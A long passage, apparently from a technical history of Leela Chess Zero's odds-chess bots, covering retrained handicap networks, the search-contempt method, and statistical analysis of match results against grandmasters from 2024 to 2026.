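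These networks are much better stand-ins for humans than the old engines that had misled Komodo's team in 2015, but even at its best, Maia wrongly predicts nearly half of all moves. Its training games also began from the normal position, so it learned how people play after winning a piece, but not how a grandmaster prepares to start with an extra one. An odds network trained against Maia can learn which tactics people tend to miss, but it probably learns less about a deliberate plan like Navara's.

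Maia, the network that imitates human players, is used only in training. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* pointed out that Leela does not consult Maia during its search. Whatever the odds network has learned about human mistakes is in its own policy and value.

### The queen-odds network

Leela Chess Zero credits the knight-odds network to marcus98 and the queen-odds network to Noah, both online names. Kaufman calls the knight network's developer Marcus87, and Noah thanks Marcogio9 for the original knight network, so marcus98, Marcus87 and Marcogio9 are probably the same person. The knight network was not yet public in November 2024, but Noah released the queen-odds network with its training games, its settings and the program that generated the games.

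*LeelaQueenOdds*, the project page by Noah (notune), states that Maia 1900 played the human's side in the training games and that Maia 2200 was a test opponent. Testing against a different network was a sensible precaution, because the odds network could have learned tricks that worked only against Maia 1900. The two Maias may still share some weaknesses that people do not have, so games against humans remained the more important test.

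Noah also warns users not to analyse normal chess with the network, because it evaluates the starting position at queen odds as completely equal. On Kaufman's scale, White is almost eight pawns behind in that position. The network's evaluation makes sense only as a forecast of the result against an opponent like Maia 1900, and the two sides probably scored about equally in the training games.

An even evaluation at the start also helps in practice, because the retrained network's values lie around the middle of the scale instead of bunching near certain loss. This leaves a wider gap between the values of good practical chances and bad ones.

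### What retraining changed

The developers no longer needed Contempt, because the network itself now reflected which positions were difficult for a human. They could also use much shorter searches. With Contempt, a sacrifice to which the policy gave a probability of 0.5% had to wait about 1,400 visits for its first look. Suppose that retraining raises this probability to 5%. The same calculation becomes

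$$1.75 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{N} = 0.33,$$

which gives about 14 visits. A move that the policy considers ten times as likely gets its first visit a hundred times sooner, and any unlikely follow-up moves benefit in the same way. The 5% is only an illustration, but the developers did find that the new network needed fewer nodes to select reasonable moves. A single RTX 4090 card could therefore play more games at once.

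One of the main aims of the retraining was to improve the openings. The Contempt version had rarely reached attacking positions against Navara. The new network learned from 200,000 games that all began a piece down, so it had examples of how such openings turned out. Kaufman still supplied an opening book, but now chose its moves based on the network's preferences and results against people.

The benefits extended beyond knight odds. At the beginning of November 2024, all four Lichess bots, including those for rook and queen odds, used the same specialized network. Later that month the rook-odds bot received a network trained for its own handicap. Kaufman wrote that it was "not a lot stronger" at rook odds than the knight-odds network, although he expected it to accept fewer draws. A combined network for knight and rook odds followed in December and was still in use a year later. The queen-for-knight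 bot never got its own network. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026), it used one made for rook odds.

Retraining may also have removed a disadvantage of larger networks. Kaufman had judged the BT4 network weaker at knight odds than the older T82. In December 2025 the queen-odds bot switched from a network based on the smaller T3 to a retrained BT4, and gained about 50 Elo points in tests against other bots. The handicaps differ, so the two results are not directly comparable, but BT4's extra capacity plausibly helped at odds only after it had been trained on suitable games.

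### Why the network had to play White

In training, White was always the strong player with a missing piece, and Black was always the imitation human with a full set. These roles are reversed when Leela gives odds as Black, so without a correction the policy would suggest human-like moves for Leela and engine-like replies for the human.

The developers solved this with an option called SwapColors, which required a special version of Lc0. Suppose Leela plays Black without the b8 knight and the human begins with 1.e4. Before the network evaluates the position, the program swaps the colours and flips the board. The network receives a position in which White has no b1 knight, Black has a pawn on e5, and it is White's turn. If the network outputs e4, the program plays the corresponding move, 1...e5, in the real game.

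Exchanging the colours loses no information, because the rules are the same for both apart from White's right to move first. Noah describes it as the only way to make the queen-odds network play Black with reasonable strength. The network had the chess knowledge to play Black, since that knowledge works once the colours are exchanged, but it had learned to associate each colour with a type of player.

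A small mismatch remains between the training games, in which White moved first, and the exchanged position, in which Black has already made a move while all of White's remaining pieces are still at home. The network can have had little or no experience of that exact situation. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman cited a survey of the queen-odds bot's games at 3'+2". An opponent needed a Lichess rating of 2767 for an even score when Leela was White, but only 2607 when it was Black. Most of the 160-point gap probably comes from the value of the first move, which the developers estimate at about 100 points in odds chess, more than in normal chess. The survey cannot show whether the mismatch accounts for any of the rest.

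### LeelaPieceOdds

The new network also allowed larger and more varied handicaps. The existing bots had left large gaps. Queen odds was more than 400 Elo points easier for the human than queen for knight, and many club players lost at blitz even with an extra queen.

A fifth bot, LeelaPieceOdds, filled these gaps. It accepted 21 handicaps with either colour, making 42 starting positions. The handicaps ranged from a knight to a queen and both rooks, and included positions missing both bishops and both knights. By December 2025 the bot had played 105,000 games.

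The developers removed only pieces from the starting positions, not pawns, because a missing pawn changes the structure and can help Leela bring its pieces out faster. When they removed one rook, it was always the queenside rook, so that Leela could still castle kingside. They kept or removed the bishops as a pair, because against a single bishop the human could arrange the pawns according to the colour of the squares it controlled, which would change the nature of the game.

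According to the LessWrong commenter, the developers had trained the network only on knight and queen odds at that time, so it had to generalize to other piece odds. The developers judged its play good enough to make "almost arbitrary" piece odds viable. Bishop odds are the most interesting case, because they had caused the clearest errors before and no training game began with a bishop missing. However, training still included positions without bishops, since they are captured later in knight-odds games, and the new policy may simply have led Leela away from the worst openings.

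### Results in autumn 2024

The retrained network first appeared on a test account, LeelaKnightOdds-dev. In early October, Kaufman reported in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* that it had won 164 games, drawn five and lost none since late September against players rated at least 2400 on Lichess, at 3'+2" or slower. He calculated a performance rating of nearly 3300. The Contempt version had performed at a little over 3000 at 3'+2" after the team went back to T82, which suggests a gain of somewhat under 300 points.

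Most opponents were rated in the 2500s, which Kaufman considered typical of players between FIDE Master and International Master. Performance ratings are unreliable when one side wins almost everything. If all five draws had been losses, Leela's performance rating would have been about 120 points lower. Still, Leela achieved this score in bullet games, on one graphics card that was sometimes running other games at the same time.

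Lenderman, the grandmaster who had earlier played Komodo at a handicap of slightly less than a full knight, next played 18 unofficial games against Leela at a much longer time control, 15'+10". Leela won 14, drew two and lost two, a score of 83%, which corresponds to a lead of 280 Elo points. At the same speed and handicap, Komodo Dragon had scored 33% against three grandmasters, which corresponds to a deficit of 120 points. The 400-point gap reflects every difference between Leela and Dragon, not just the new network.

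After the Navara match, Kaufman had estimated that a well-prepared player would need a rating of about 2500 for even chances against the Contempt version at this speed. Lenderman was rated about 2500, so by that estimate he should have scored close to 50%, but he scored 17%. The sampling error alone is large enough that Leela's true lead could have been as small as 130 rating points. Lenderman also reportedly started to play too fast after about ten games, which would make Leela look stronger than it was.

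Another grandmaster, an anonymous player from Israel, did better against the retrained network. Kaufman at first reported a 5.5–4.5 loss, but Blass checked the games and found that one of the player's losses had been at 3'+2". The nine rapid games, played at 15'+5", ended in a 4.5–4.5 tie.

### The match with Awonder Liang

Liang was an American grandmaster rated 2687 and ranked 42nd in the world. *Leela vs GM Awonder Liang* (Marcogio9, 2024) announced the match for 12 December as the first official event for a network specialized in knight odds. Leela had White and started without a knight, alternating between the b1 and g1 knights. The match would go to the first player to win six games. The initial time control was 10 minutes plus 5 seconds per move, but Liang could ask for a different one after each pair of games.

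Liang did better in the slower games, with one win and three draws in four games at 10'+5" and 8'+3". At 3'+2" he drew four games and lost six. The final score was six wins for Leela, one for Liang and seven draws.

Navara had also played most of his match at 3'+2", and the games at that speed are the best available comparison of Leela before and after retraining:

| | Navara, March 2024 | Liang, December 2024 |
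|---|---|---|
| FIDE rating | 2669 (blitz 2688) | 2687 |
| Leela's network | BT4 with Contempt | Odds network for knight and rook odds |
| Opening book | Short book, switched off for the last four games | Kaufman's updated book |
| Human's wins, draws, losses at 3'+2" | +4 =1 −1 | +0 =4 −6 |
| Human's score | 75% | 20% |

By the Elo formula, Navara's 75% score put him 191 points ahead of Leela, while Liang's 20% score put him 241 points behind. Leela's performance rating at this speed rose from about 2500 to about 2930.

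### How certain is the improvement?

The samples are small. If $\sigma_E$ is the standard error of a score $E$, the standard error of the corresponding rating gap is approximately

$$\sigma_D = \frac{400}{\ln 10} \cdot \frac{\sigma_E}{E(1-E)}.$$

Navara's six results give $\sigma_E = 0.156$, or about 145 Elo points. Liang's ten give 0.077, or 84 points, because so many of his games were draws. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{145^2 + 84^2}$, about 167 points, so the 95% range runs from about 100 to 770 points. This range is approximate because there were so few games.

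Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole change. The two players had four wins, five draws and seven losses between them. Drawing six of these 16 results at random for Navara would give him 4.5 points or more only about once in 94 attempts.

In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, Kaufman soon reported similar results for two other players from the world's top fifty, both at 3'+2". Anish Giri, ranked 22nd, drew six games and lost 17. Jordan van Foreest, ranked 48th, drew one and lost four, although he had beaten Stockfish 2–1 in rapid games at two-pawn odds in 2020. Another forum member then added one win and three losses from an account that was almost certainly Giri's.

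Including Liang's ten games, the humans had one win, 11 draws and 30 losses, or 15% of the points. That score corresponds to a rating 295 points below Leela's and puts the change since March at 486 points, with a range of roughly 180 to 790. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from Navara's six games, and later games cannot reduce that part.

It is harder to say how much of the change came from retraining. Preparation may be the most important difference on the human side. Navara had studied the bot's games closely, while Giri and van Foreest were playing casual games online. It is unknown how thoroughly Liang prepared. A player as well prepared as Navara might have scored more than 20% against the new network.

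Leela's old configuration was also not the best one available. If Kaufman was right that T82 played knight odds better than BT4, the Navara match made the Contempt version look weaker than it was. The Lichess results avoid this problem because they compare the retrained network with T82. They give an estimate of just under 300 points, well below 432, but few of the Lichess opponents were grandmasters.

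The opening book also changed, as Kaufman had confirmed before the Liang match that it would. A better book could have helped Leela reach the attacking positions it had missed against Navara, especially at a speed that left the human little time to solve new problems. The book's effect is hard to separate from the network's because Kaufman chose the lines partly by what the network preferred.

Two other possible causes matter less. The mix of handicaps should have been about the same, because the missing knight alternated in both matches. A different mix could have affected the comparison, since Navara had scored 4–1 in games without the b1 knight and 3–2 in those without the g1 knight. A rule ended Liang's match after six losses, so his last game had to be a loss, but excluding it would raise his score only from 20% to 22%.

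The Leela Chess Zero project attributed the "tremendous improvement" since March to the specialized network. That is the most plausible main cause, because the bot's Lichess results jumped when the new network arrived in September, months before the Liang match. A gain of about 300 points would fit both the Lichess results and the two matches. In a cleaner test, the same grandmaster would have played both networks with the same opening book, preferably without knowing which was which.

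## 2025: why deeper search made the engine weaker, and a search that avoids it

Awonder Liang had held his own against the retrained network only in his slower games, which gave him about 15 minutes at most. In December 2024, Kaufman (2024) announced a much slower test in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Joel Benjamin, who had received pawn odds from Rybka in 2007, would play eight games with 60 minutes per player plus 30 seconds per move. According to Kaufman, no engine had played a grandmaster, or even an International Master, at knight odds with a time control longer than rapid.

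Benjamin was 60 years old and a three-time US champion. His FIDE rating had slipped to 2473, but few grandmasters knew engines as well as he did. He had been IBM's grandmaster consultant for Deep Blue's 1997 match with Kasparov, according to Leela Chess Zero's announcement. To practise, he had played 77 games against the knight-odds bot at 10'+3", winning one (in 129 moves), drawing 14 and losing 62.

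The original plan was for 90 minutes a game plus increments. Benjamin thought he would do no worse with an hour, because a player with an extra knight has many winning moves and mainly needs to check for oversights. The shorter games fitted into three days, from 25 to 27 January 2025. Leela played White, starting without the b1 knight in one game and without the g1 knight in the next. It examined 20,000 nodes per move, which took about a second on a graphics card that sometimes ran a dozen games at once.

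Benjamin won the first two games and drew the third. After that first day the team raised the limit to 30,000 nodes, or about 1.5 seconds a move. Leela then won one game and drew four. In his report to the forum, Kaufman called the last of these a "miracle draw" from a losing endgame. Benjamin won the match 4.5–3.5. Leela scored two points from four games without the g1 knight and 1.5 from four without the b1 knight. Kaufman wrote that it had struggled more without the b1 knight, where 1.e4 seems to work less well. He had given the same explanation for Dragon's results against Wirig.

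By the Elo formula, Leela's performance rating was about 2430, with a 95% range of roughly 2280 to 2580. After the Navara match, Kaufman had estimated the Contempt version's rating in classical chess at 2300. Retraining had probably helped at slow speeds too, but eight games are too few to be sure.

The extra time helped Benjamin a great deal. His practice games put him about 375 points behind Leela, and the match, with roughly seven times as much thinking time, put him about 45 points ahead. That is a gain of nearly 420 points, while the developers' rule of 50 points per doubling of time predicts only 140. Kaufman had warned that time pressure decided many of the practice games. People may also play less carefully in practice, but the gap is so large that the rule, which the developers devised for normal chess, probably understates how much extra time helps a player who is a knight ahead.

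### Did the extra nodes help?

Kaufman thought the higher limit had helped, but admitted it "could be just a coincidence". If the same eight results had come in random order, Leela would have scored half a point or less in the first three games about one time in eleven.

The bot's other results that week looked impressive. By 31 January it had lost only two of nearly 1,500 blitz games since the increase, excluding crashes and disconnections. Fabiano Caruana, then second in the FIDE rankings, scored half a point in nine games at 3'+2". Anthony Wirig, who had won four of his nine rapid games against Komodo Dragon, played 169 blitz and bullet games against the bot without winning any.

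But the bot was already very hard to beat at these speeds before the increase. Kaufman told Restrepo (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, that nobody had beaten it in nearly a thousand bullet games since the current network arrived on 11 December. Blass found the clearest sign of weakness under the old limit, two losses at 15'+10" to a player rated well below 2600 on Lichess. Benjamin faced both limits, but three games at one and five at the other are too few to separate the effect of the nodes from luck, so the benefit of 30,000 nodes remains a plausible guess.

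### Why a longer search hurt

Forum member Jouni Uski complained that the match combined knight odds with time odds of a hundred to one. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, agreed about the time odds but replied that more time would have made Leela play worse. Each handicap had a best number of nodes, beyond which the engine's results declined.

According to Joshi, the team limited the search to about 800 nodes for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. Kaufman explained that "searching deeper just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless", and that it then picks the move that would hold out longest against Stockfish. A bot that looks only a little further ahead than its human opponent will still try moves that a strong engine would refute.

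This still happens with the retrained network, even though its values already allow for human mistakes, because of the way PUCT handles the opponent's turns. The earlier example illustrates this. The trap is worth +0.4 to Leela after the natural reply and −0.9 after the refutation, while the quiet move is worth −0.7.

Suppose that the odds network, which has learned to predict human moves, gives the natural reply a probability of 95% and the refutation 5%. The search starts with the natural reply, which is worth −0.4 from the opponent's side. With Lc0's default settings, an untried move counts as 0.33 worse than that, and the refutation gets its first visit when

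$$-0.73 + 1.75 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{N} \;>\; -0.4 + 1.75 \times 0.95 \times \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N}.$$

This first happens at $N = 44$. The refutation then turns out to be worth +0.9 to the opponent, so much more than the natural reply that every further visit goes to it until the total has passed 1,200. If the values of the two replies stay fixed, the average for the trap develops as follows:

| Visits after the trap | Natural reply | Refutation | Average value for Leela |
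|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 44 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 73 | 44 | 29 | −0.12 |
| 150 | 44 | 106 | −0.52 |
| 286 | 44 | 242 | −0.70 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 956 | −0.84 |

Beyond 286 visits, the trap looks worse than the quiet move and Leela stops choosing it, even though the human is still as likely to fall for it. The same thing happens at each of the opponent's later turns that the search examines thoroughly, so a long search gradually replaces the fallible player of the training games with a nearly perfect one.

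A node limit prevents this by stopping the search early, which makes it a crude model of the opponent's strength. The limits differ so much because the team tuned them against opponents of different strengths. These were bots trained to play like humans, set to a level that gave both sides fairly even chances. At queen odds, an even opponent is a much weaker player, who overlooks refutations that a short search would find.

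The limit has two drawbacks. It restricts Leela's search for its own best moves as much as its search for the opponent's replies, and it stays the same for every opponent, because the bot has no information about who is playing or how much time they have left. The team therefore assumed the opponent was a grandmaster playing rapid chess, normally the strongest opponent the bot would meet on Lichess. Benjamin had far more time and could be expected to see more, so the limit was raised after the first day.

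In the tests against human-like bots, 15,000 nodes gave the best results at knight odds. The team chose 20,000 because it thought setting the limit too low was more dangerous than setting it too high. Kaufman did not know why 30,000 seemed even better against people. One possible reason is that the test bots imitated grandmasters in fast games, although the improvement he saw was mostly in blitz.

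### Blass's objection

Uri Blass did not accept that an engine should have to cut its search short to play well. He wrote that if a deeper search evaluates every move as losing when the engine is winning in practice, the search strategy is wrong. He said a correct search would give each of the opponent's moves a probability and calculate the expected result. Before the match, he had argued that even an engine that relies on traps should benefit from more time, because it can look for better ones. He added that more time should also help Leela win positions it had already turned around.

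Kaufman agreed with the principle but said that nobody had yet found a better search for odds games. He thought that an alpha-beta engine such as Stockfish might do even better than Leela if someone trained a suitable network for it, since its evaluation would be less likely to collapse as the search went deeper. No one had tried this, and it could also turn out worse, because alpha-beta search assumes the best reply from the start.

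Blass's proposal is easy to apply to the trap, whose average value depends only on $m$, the probability that the human misses the refutation, and more searching doesn't change $m$. It is harder to estimate $m$ well for every position in the tree. The network's policy provides an estimate, but it reflects the players in the training games, and a grandmaster with an hour to think will find many moves that they missed.

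Within three hours of Kaufman's reply, another forum member, Caleb Bash, posted a link to a modified version of Lc0 that limited how far the search could improve the opponent's replies. Its author had reported better results at queen odds with 20,000 nodes, though from only a few games.

### How search-contempt works

Ameya Joshi, an independent researcher who uses the name amjshl online, developed the method, named it search-contempt, and published a paper on it in April 2025. It keeps PUCT for Leela's own turns. On the opponent's turns, it uses PUCT only up to a fixed number of visits, then selects replies at random in proportion to the visits each had received by then.

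To state the rule exactly, let $d_s$ be the depth of position $s$ in the search tree. The current position has depth 0, so Leela is to move at even depths and the opponent at odd ones. The new setting $N_{\text{scl}}$, short for "search-contempt node limit", is the number of visits after which the proportions freeze. At that moment the program stores the visits that each reply has received:

$$N_{\text{scl}}(s,a) = N(s,a) \quad \text{when} \quad \sum_b N(s,b) = N_{\text{scl}}.$$

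The probability that the next visit follows move $a$ depends on the depth. If $d_s$ is even, or if the position has received no more than $N_{\text{scl}}$ visits, the search applies the ordinary rule:

$$P_{\text{mcts}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \arg\max_b \left[Q(s,b) + U(s,b)\right], \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If $d_s$ is odd and the position has received more than $N_{\text{scl}}$ visits, the search draws a reply from the frozen shares:

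$$P_{\text{mcts}}(s,a) = \frac{N_{\text{scl}}(s,a)}{N_{\text{scl}}}.$$

Joshi calls this last step Thompson sampling, although Thompson sampling usually updates its probabilities as new results come in. Here they stay fixed regardless of how good the replies turn out to be. If $N_{\text{scl}}$ is infinite, the probabilities are never frozen and the method is identical to PUCT.

In the example, a limit of 73 visits freezes the shares at 60% for the natural reply and 40% for the refutation. From then on the trap is worth

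$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times (-0.9) = -0.12,$$

whether the search makes a hundred visits or a million. That is better than −0.7, so Leela plays the trap. The result is the same as in Blass's calculation with $m = 0.6$.

More visits still help. Of 10,000 further visits to the position after the trap, about 6,000 go to the natural reply, where Leela searches for the best way to punish it. The other 4,000 go to the refutation, where Leela searches for the best defence. PUCT would have sent nearly all of them to the refutation. In a real game the extra search can raise both values, because Leela's own moves continue to improve while the opponent's do not. The same rule applies on each of the opponent's later turns.

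*Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero*, amjshl's documentation for the modified engine, describes the setting as an upper limit on the number of nodes the opponent searches. It recommends a higher value against stronger players, and 28 for queen odds.

A frozen share depends on the policy, the exploration constant and the limit, however, so the 60% in the example does not measure how often people miss the move. Benjamin, with an hour on his clock, might have missed it less often than the roughly 15% of the time that makes the trap worthwhile, and the frozen shares would then have led Leela to choose the wrong move.

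A low limit can also make the search miss a refutation. With the recommended value of 28, the refutation in this example would not have received a single visit before the freeze. Its share would be zero, and under Joshi's formula the search could never try it from that position. The trap would keep its value of +0.4, and the search would find the refutation only after Leela had played the trap. Leela did make blunders of this kind, and they led to some of the later changes.

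### Results at queen odds

Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The first two columns of results give win percentages. The last column converts the difference between them into Elo points, treating the percentages as if they were scores.

| Nodes per move | PUCT | Search-contempt | Difference (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% | 111 |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% | 160 |
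| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% | 447 |

With PUCT, the results improved up to 800 nodes, then fell almost to their starting level by 20,000. With search-contempt they kept improving. Search-contempt was already ahead at 800 nodes, where both searches did about the same amount of work. Even at that old limit, which the team had tuned for PUCT, PUCT evidently overestimated how often the opponent would find good replies. The freeze can affect a search of only 100 nodes because its limit is 28 visits.

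The paper does not identify the opponent or give the number of games. About 165 games at each setting would be needed to show clearly that the drop from 35.25% to 25.40% was not due to chance. For the much larger difference between 25.40% and 81.73%, a few dozen games would be enough. Kaufman's separate tests at knight odds, where 15,000 nodes did best, make it unlikely that the decline with PUCT was due to chance.

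On 27 February 2025, Kaufman (2025) announced in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots* that the odds team had already switched all four standard bots to the method. Tests against other bots had shown a substantial improvement at every handicap, which extends the evidence beyond queen odds. He wrote that the bots no longer needed a limit on total nodes to avoid worse results. He was more cautious about human opponents, against whom the first results were only promising.

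Joshi estimates the gain against people online at around 150 Elo points in the paper, and at 100 to 200 in an earlier write-up. Joshi does not explain in either how many games this rests on, or how the estimate allowed for changes in opponents and opening books. A gain of 150 points is still considerable, since a player who had scored 25% against the old version would expect about 12% against the new one.

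It is also much smaller than the gain in the table, where switching from PUCT at its best setting to search-contempt at 20,000 nodes adds 366 points, if the percentages are scores. One reason may be that the bots shared their hardware and did not search that many nodes in every online game. The choice of test opponent is another likely reason. Komodo's results against old engines had poorly predicted its results against grandmasters, and a test bot that makes the same kinds of mistakes in every game is easier to exploit than a varied group of people, some of whom are trying to learn how the engine plays.

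### What the team changed afterwards

By December 2025 the odds bots no longer used the original form of search-contempt. Lucario6607 had developed a variable version, which he described in the thread Kaufman started to mark the bots' millionth game. This version divides the visits at the opponent's turns into two parts. One part continues an ordinary PUCT search, which prevents most of the blunders that a low limit would cause. The other part, which grows as the search goes on, samples from the frozen shares.

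In the trap example, the PUCT visits would eventually find the refutation even if it had no visits at the freeze. But they also bring back some of the old problem. Lucario6607 wrote that the search still "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying for tricks. Joshi had written that with a fixed limit on the opponent, more nodes always made the engine stronger. That may hold for the original method in his tests, but the safer version seems to have lost part of this advantage.

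The node limit also remained. Shortly before December, another developer, Borg, added a variable limit, which Kaufman had suggested. In January Kaufman had already proposed letting Leela search more once it was no longer losing. This fits the example, because from a level or winning position Leela has less need of a trap that a good reply would refute and more need to avoid mistakes that would lose the game.

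Lucario6607 mentioned another idea, borrowed from an attack on the Go program KataGo. The network that imitates the human would run its own small search at each of its turns, without access to everything Leela's search had found up to then. Search-contempt only approximates this separation, because the visits before the freeze come from the same tree and network that Leela uses for itself. The team had not yet tried the idea in its bots.

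### Search-contempt in normal chess

Joshi's main ambition was to use search-contempt for training ordinary chess networks. Self-play has to produce varied games with a reasonable mix of wins, draws and losses. Strong engines draw nearly all their games when they always play their best moves, so AlphaZero and Leela add randomness. After the search, they choose move $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}},$$

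where $\tau$ is a setting called temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the probability is proportional to the visits. In the search of the starting position described earlier, 1.e4 had 128 visits and 1.g4 had 11, so the engine would play 1.e4 about 12 times as often. At $\tau = 0.5$ the ratio is squared and rises to about 135.

Joshi measured the effect of temperature in sets of 100 self-play games, with 1,000 visits per move. The share of decisive games rose from about 5% at a low temperature to 58% at a high one.

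Search-contempt produced the same ratio of 1.38 at the low temperature when $N_{\text{scl}}$ was only 5. Each side then chose moves as if its opponent would barely search. Joshi found far more sacrifices, trapped pieces and unusual material balances in these games than in games with PUCT. From a quick look, he estimated that interesting positions were 20 to 30 times as common.

In one of these games, White had a level position, and the best move was a quiet rook move to d1. Search-contempt instead pushed a pawn to d6. The network evaluated the resulting position at 0.004, almost exactly level, but a proper search gave −0.82, which is close to lost. The pawn push would be terrible in a serious game against a strong opponent, but it may be valuable for training because the next network can learn from a position that the current one misjudges badly. A PUCT search would have revealed the problem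 and avoided the position, so it would not have appeared in the training games.

Joshi compared the two ways of adding variety in a 100-game match between search-contempt, with $N_{\text{scl}} = 5$ and the low temperature, and PUCT with the high temperature. Search-contempt won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17. Its 60% score corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points.

The standard error of that score is 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 53% to 67%, or a lead of 21 to 122 Elo points. Search-contempt was very probably stronger, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

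The match also provides little evidence about which search is better for normal play. Both sides played below their real strength, one because of random moves and the other because its search underestimated the opponent's strength. Joshi acknowledges that a low $N_{\text{scl}}$ weakens an engine's play, and he did not match search-contempt against PUCT at the low temperature. He showed that search-contempt gave up less strength than a high temperature did for the same proportion of decisive games. It could not replace temperature entirely, because it did nothing to prevent repeated games. All the games had diverged by move 4 at the high temperature, but this took until about move 30 at the low one, with or without search-contempt.

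### The training plan that nobody has tested

Joshi argues that better games would let a network learn faster. He proposes starting from the best existing network, with 1,000 visits per move and an $N_{\text{scl}}$ of 5. After about 3,000 games, he would train the network on them and adjust $N_{\text{scl}}$ so that decisive games were again about as common as draws. Once $N_{\text{scl}}$ stopped changing, after perhaps 30,000 games, he would double the number of visits and repeat the process. Joshi describes the figures as speculative, and the paper does not include a network trained this way.

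The paper's larger claim is that a few hundred thousand games, costing tens of thousands of dollars, might be enough to train a top engine from scratch. Joshi's main evidence is how much the odds networks improved after a similar number of games.

That comparison is weak. The odds networks did not start from scratch, and Kaufman thought they would have needed millions of games if they had. They were also learning positions that the original networks played badly, which left much more room for rapid improvement than normal chess does. Joshi's schedule starts with an existing network too, so even if it worked, it would not test the claim about training from scratch.

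Joshi also suggested that training on positions found by search-contempt might make an engine less vulnerable to opponents who deliberately look for its weaknesses, because the search steers toward positions that the network misjudges. The pawn push to d6 shows how such positions could enter the training games. No one has trained such a network and then attacked it, so it is not known whether it would be harder to exploit.

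### Adoption outside the odds bots

Almost all the independent support for search-contempt comes from odds chess. Joshi credits a user called Rust with testing the improvement separately and finding bugs in the code. Kaufman's tests before the February upgrade covered four handicaps, and the odds bots still used the method at the end of the year. No one else seems to have published a repeat of the match that produced the 70-point result in normal chess.

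In August 2025, Joshi offered the code to the main Lc0 project (amjshl, 2025). It included a new setting that evens out or sharpens the frozen shares, which he thought might reduce the odds bot's blunders. The code did not slow the engine when search-contempt was switched off. One of the project's developers questioned some changes to how the program encodes positions, and Joshi explained that the bot needed them to play Black. The code had not become part of the main engine by November.

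By then, the project had made it easier to add search methods. Leela Chess Zero's *Recent Releases of lc0* describes how version 0.32 was reorganized so that several could exist side by side. Search-contempt was not among the four included, which were the standard search, an experimental one that recognizes when different move orders lead to the same position, and two simple ones that rely directly on the network's value or policy.

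It is also absent from the project's progress report of April 2026, which Jung (2026), in *Lc0 Status Update*, reposted on a German computer-chess forum. The developers had rewritten their training software and tried to improve the BT4 network through further self-play, but every attempt only got back to its previous strength. Joshi's method is meant for this situation, but there is no sign in the report that they tried it. According to Leela Chess Zero, the people who program and train the odds bots work independently of the regular project. This may be one reason why the main engine still lacks a search that the bots adopted within weeks.

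## 2025 and 2026: rook and queen odds against masters and top grandmasters

By the start of 2025, the retrained bot was beating nearly everyone at knight odds in blitz. Its 8.5–0.5 win over Fabiano Caruana, which Kaufman reported on 28 January, came a month before search-contempt made it stronger. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that, by early May, players from the world's top fifty had scored 4% in 80 games against the version then in use, without a win. With results this lopsided at knight odds, larger handicaps had become the more interesting test.

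Most of the figures from this period come from Kaufman, who is reporting on his own project. He runs the bots on his home computers, writes their opening books and chooses their networks. But the games are public on Lichess, so anyone can check the scores, as Blass did when he corrected Kaufman's count of an Israeli grandmaster's games.

The public record doesn't show how hard the humans tried. In a casual online game, a player can experiment, resign early, chat with an audience or stop whenever he likes. Two events offered prize money, one in Jerusalem in November 2025 and one on Lichess in March 2026, so their results are stronger evidence.

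| Date | Opponent | Odds | Time control | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Caruana | Knight | 3'+2" | +8 =1 −0 | 8.5–0.5 |
| May 2025 | Nakamura | Knight | 3'+2" | +13 =2 −1 | 14–2 |
| 2025 | Nakamura | Queen | Bullet | | Drawn match |
| June 2025 | Nakamura | Rook | 3'+2" | +7 =5 −2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90'+30" | +18 =8 −5 | 22–9 |
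| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3'+1" | | 14–20 |

### Nakamura at knight and rook odds

Nakamura, who had lost narrowly to Komodo at much smaller odds in 2016, planned to play only three games against Leela at knight odds. Leela started every game without the g1 knight. Nakamura won the first game and lost the next two, then decided to continue until he won again. He did not win again, and after 16 games he had one win, two draws and 13 losses, ten of them in a row.

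His score of 12.5% was about three times that of the other top players, but it still put him 338 Elo points behind Leela. Kaufman thought some opening preparation and less talking to his viewers would have helped. He added that Nakamura regularly wins Titled Tuesday, an online blitz tournament, while talking.

Kaufman suggested 10'+5" as a fair time control for a rematch. Another forum member asked whether anyone could be 338 rating points stronger with three times as much time. Kaufman accepted the objection and put the gain at roughly 200 points. But he thought the score exaggerated the gap, because Nakamura had resigned some games early once he was interested only in winning. With one more point in the match, Nakamura's deficit would have been 255 rating points, which would make a match at 10'+5" fairly close.

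Other grandmasters needed far more games to win one. David Paravyan played well over a hundred blitz games at knight odds before his first win, and won only a few more in several hundred.

After losing at knight odds, Nakamura still expected to win easily at rook odds in blitz, while Kaufman thought that match would be a toss-up. Nakamura lost it by five points at the end of June, though he had White, and so the first move, in eight of the 14 games. According to Kaufman, the result surprised Nakamura, who had thought an extra rook would help him much more than an extra knight. Nakamura said he was "on tilt", meaning that frustration was affecting his play, but both his wins came near the end. The bot had a faster graphics card by then, which Kaufman considered a modest help.

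Nakamura's deficit fell from 338 points at knight odds to 130 at rook odds, a difference of 208. If the first move is worth about 100 points in odds chess, as the developers estimate, having it in eight of 14 games explains about 57 points of the difference. That leaves around 150 points for receiving a rook instead of a knight. But the standard error of the difference is about 135 points, so these two matches alone don't prove that rook odds are easier.

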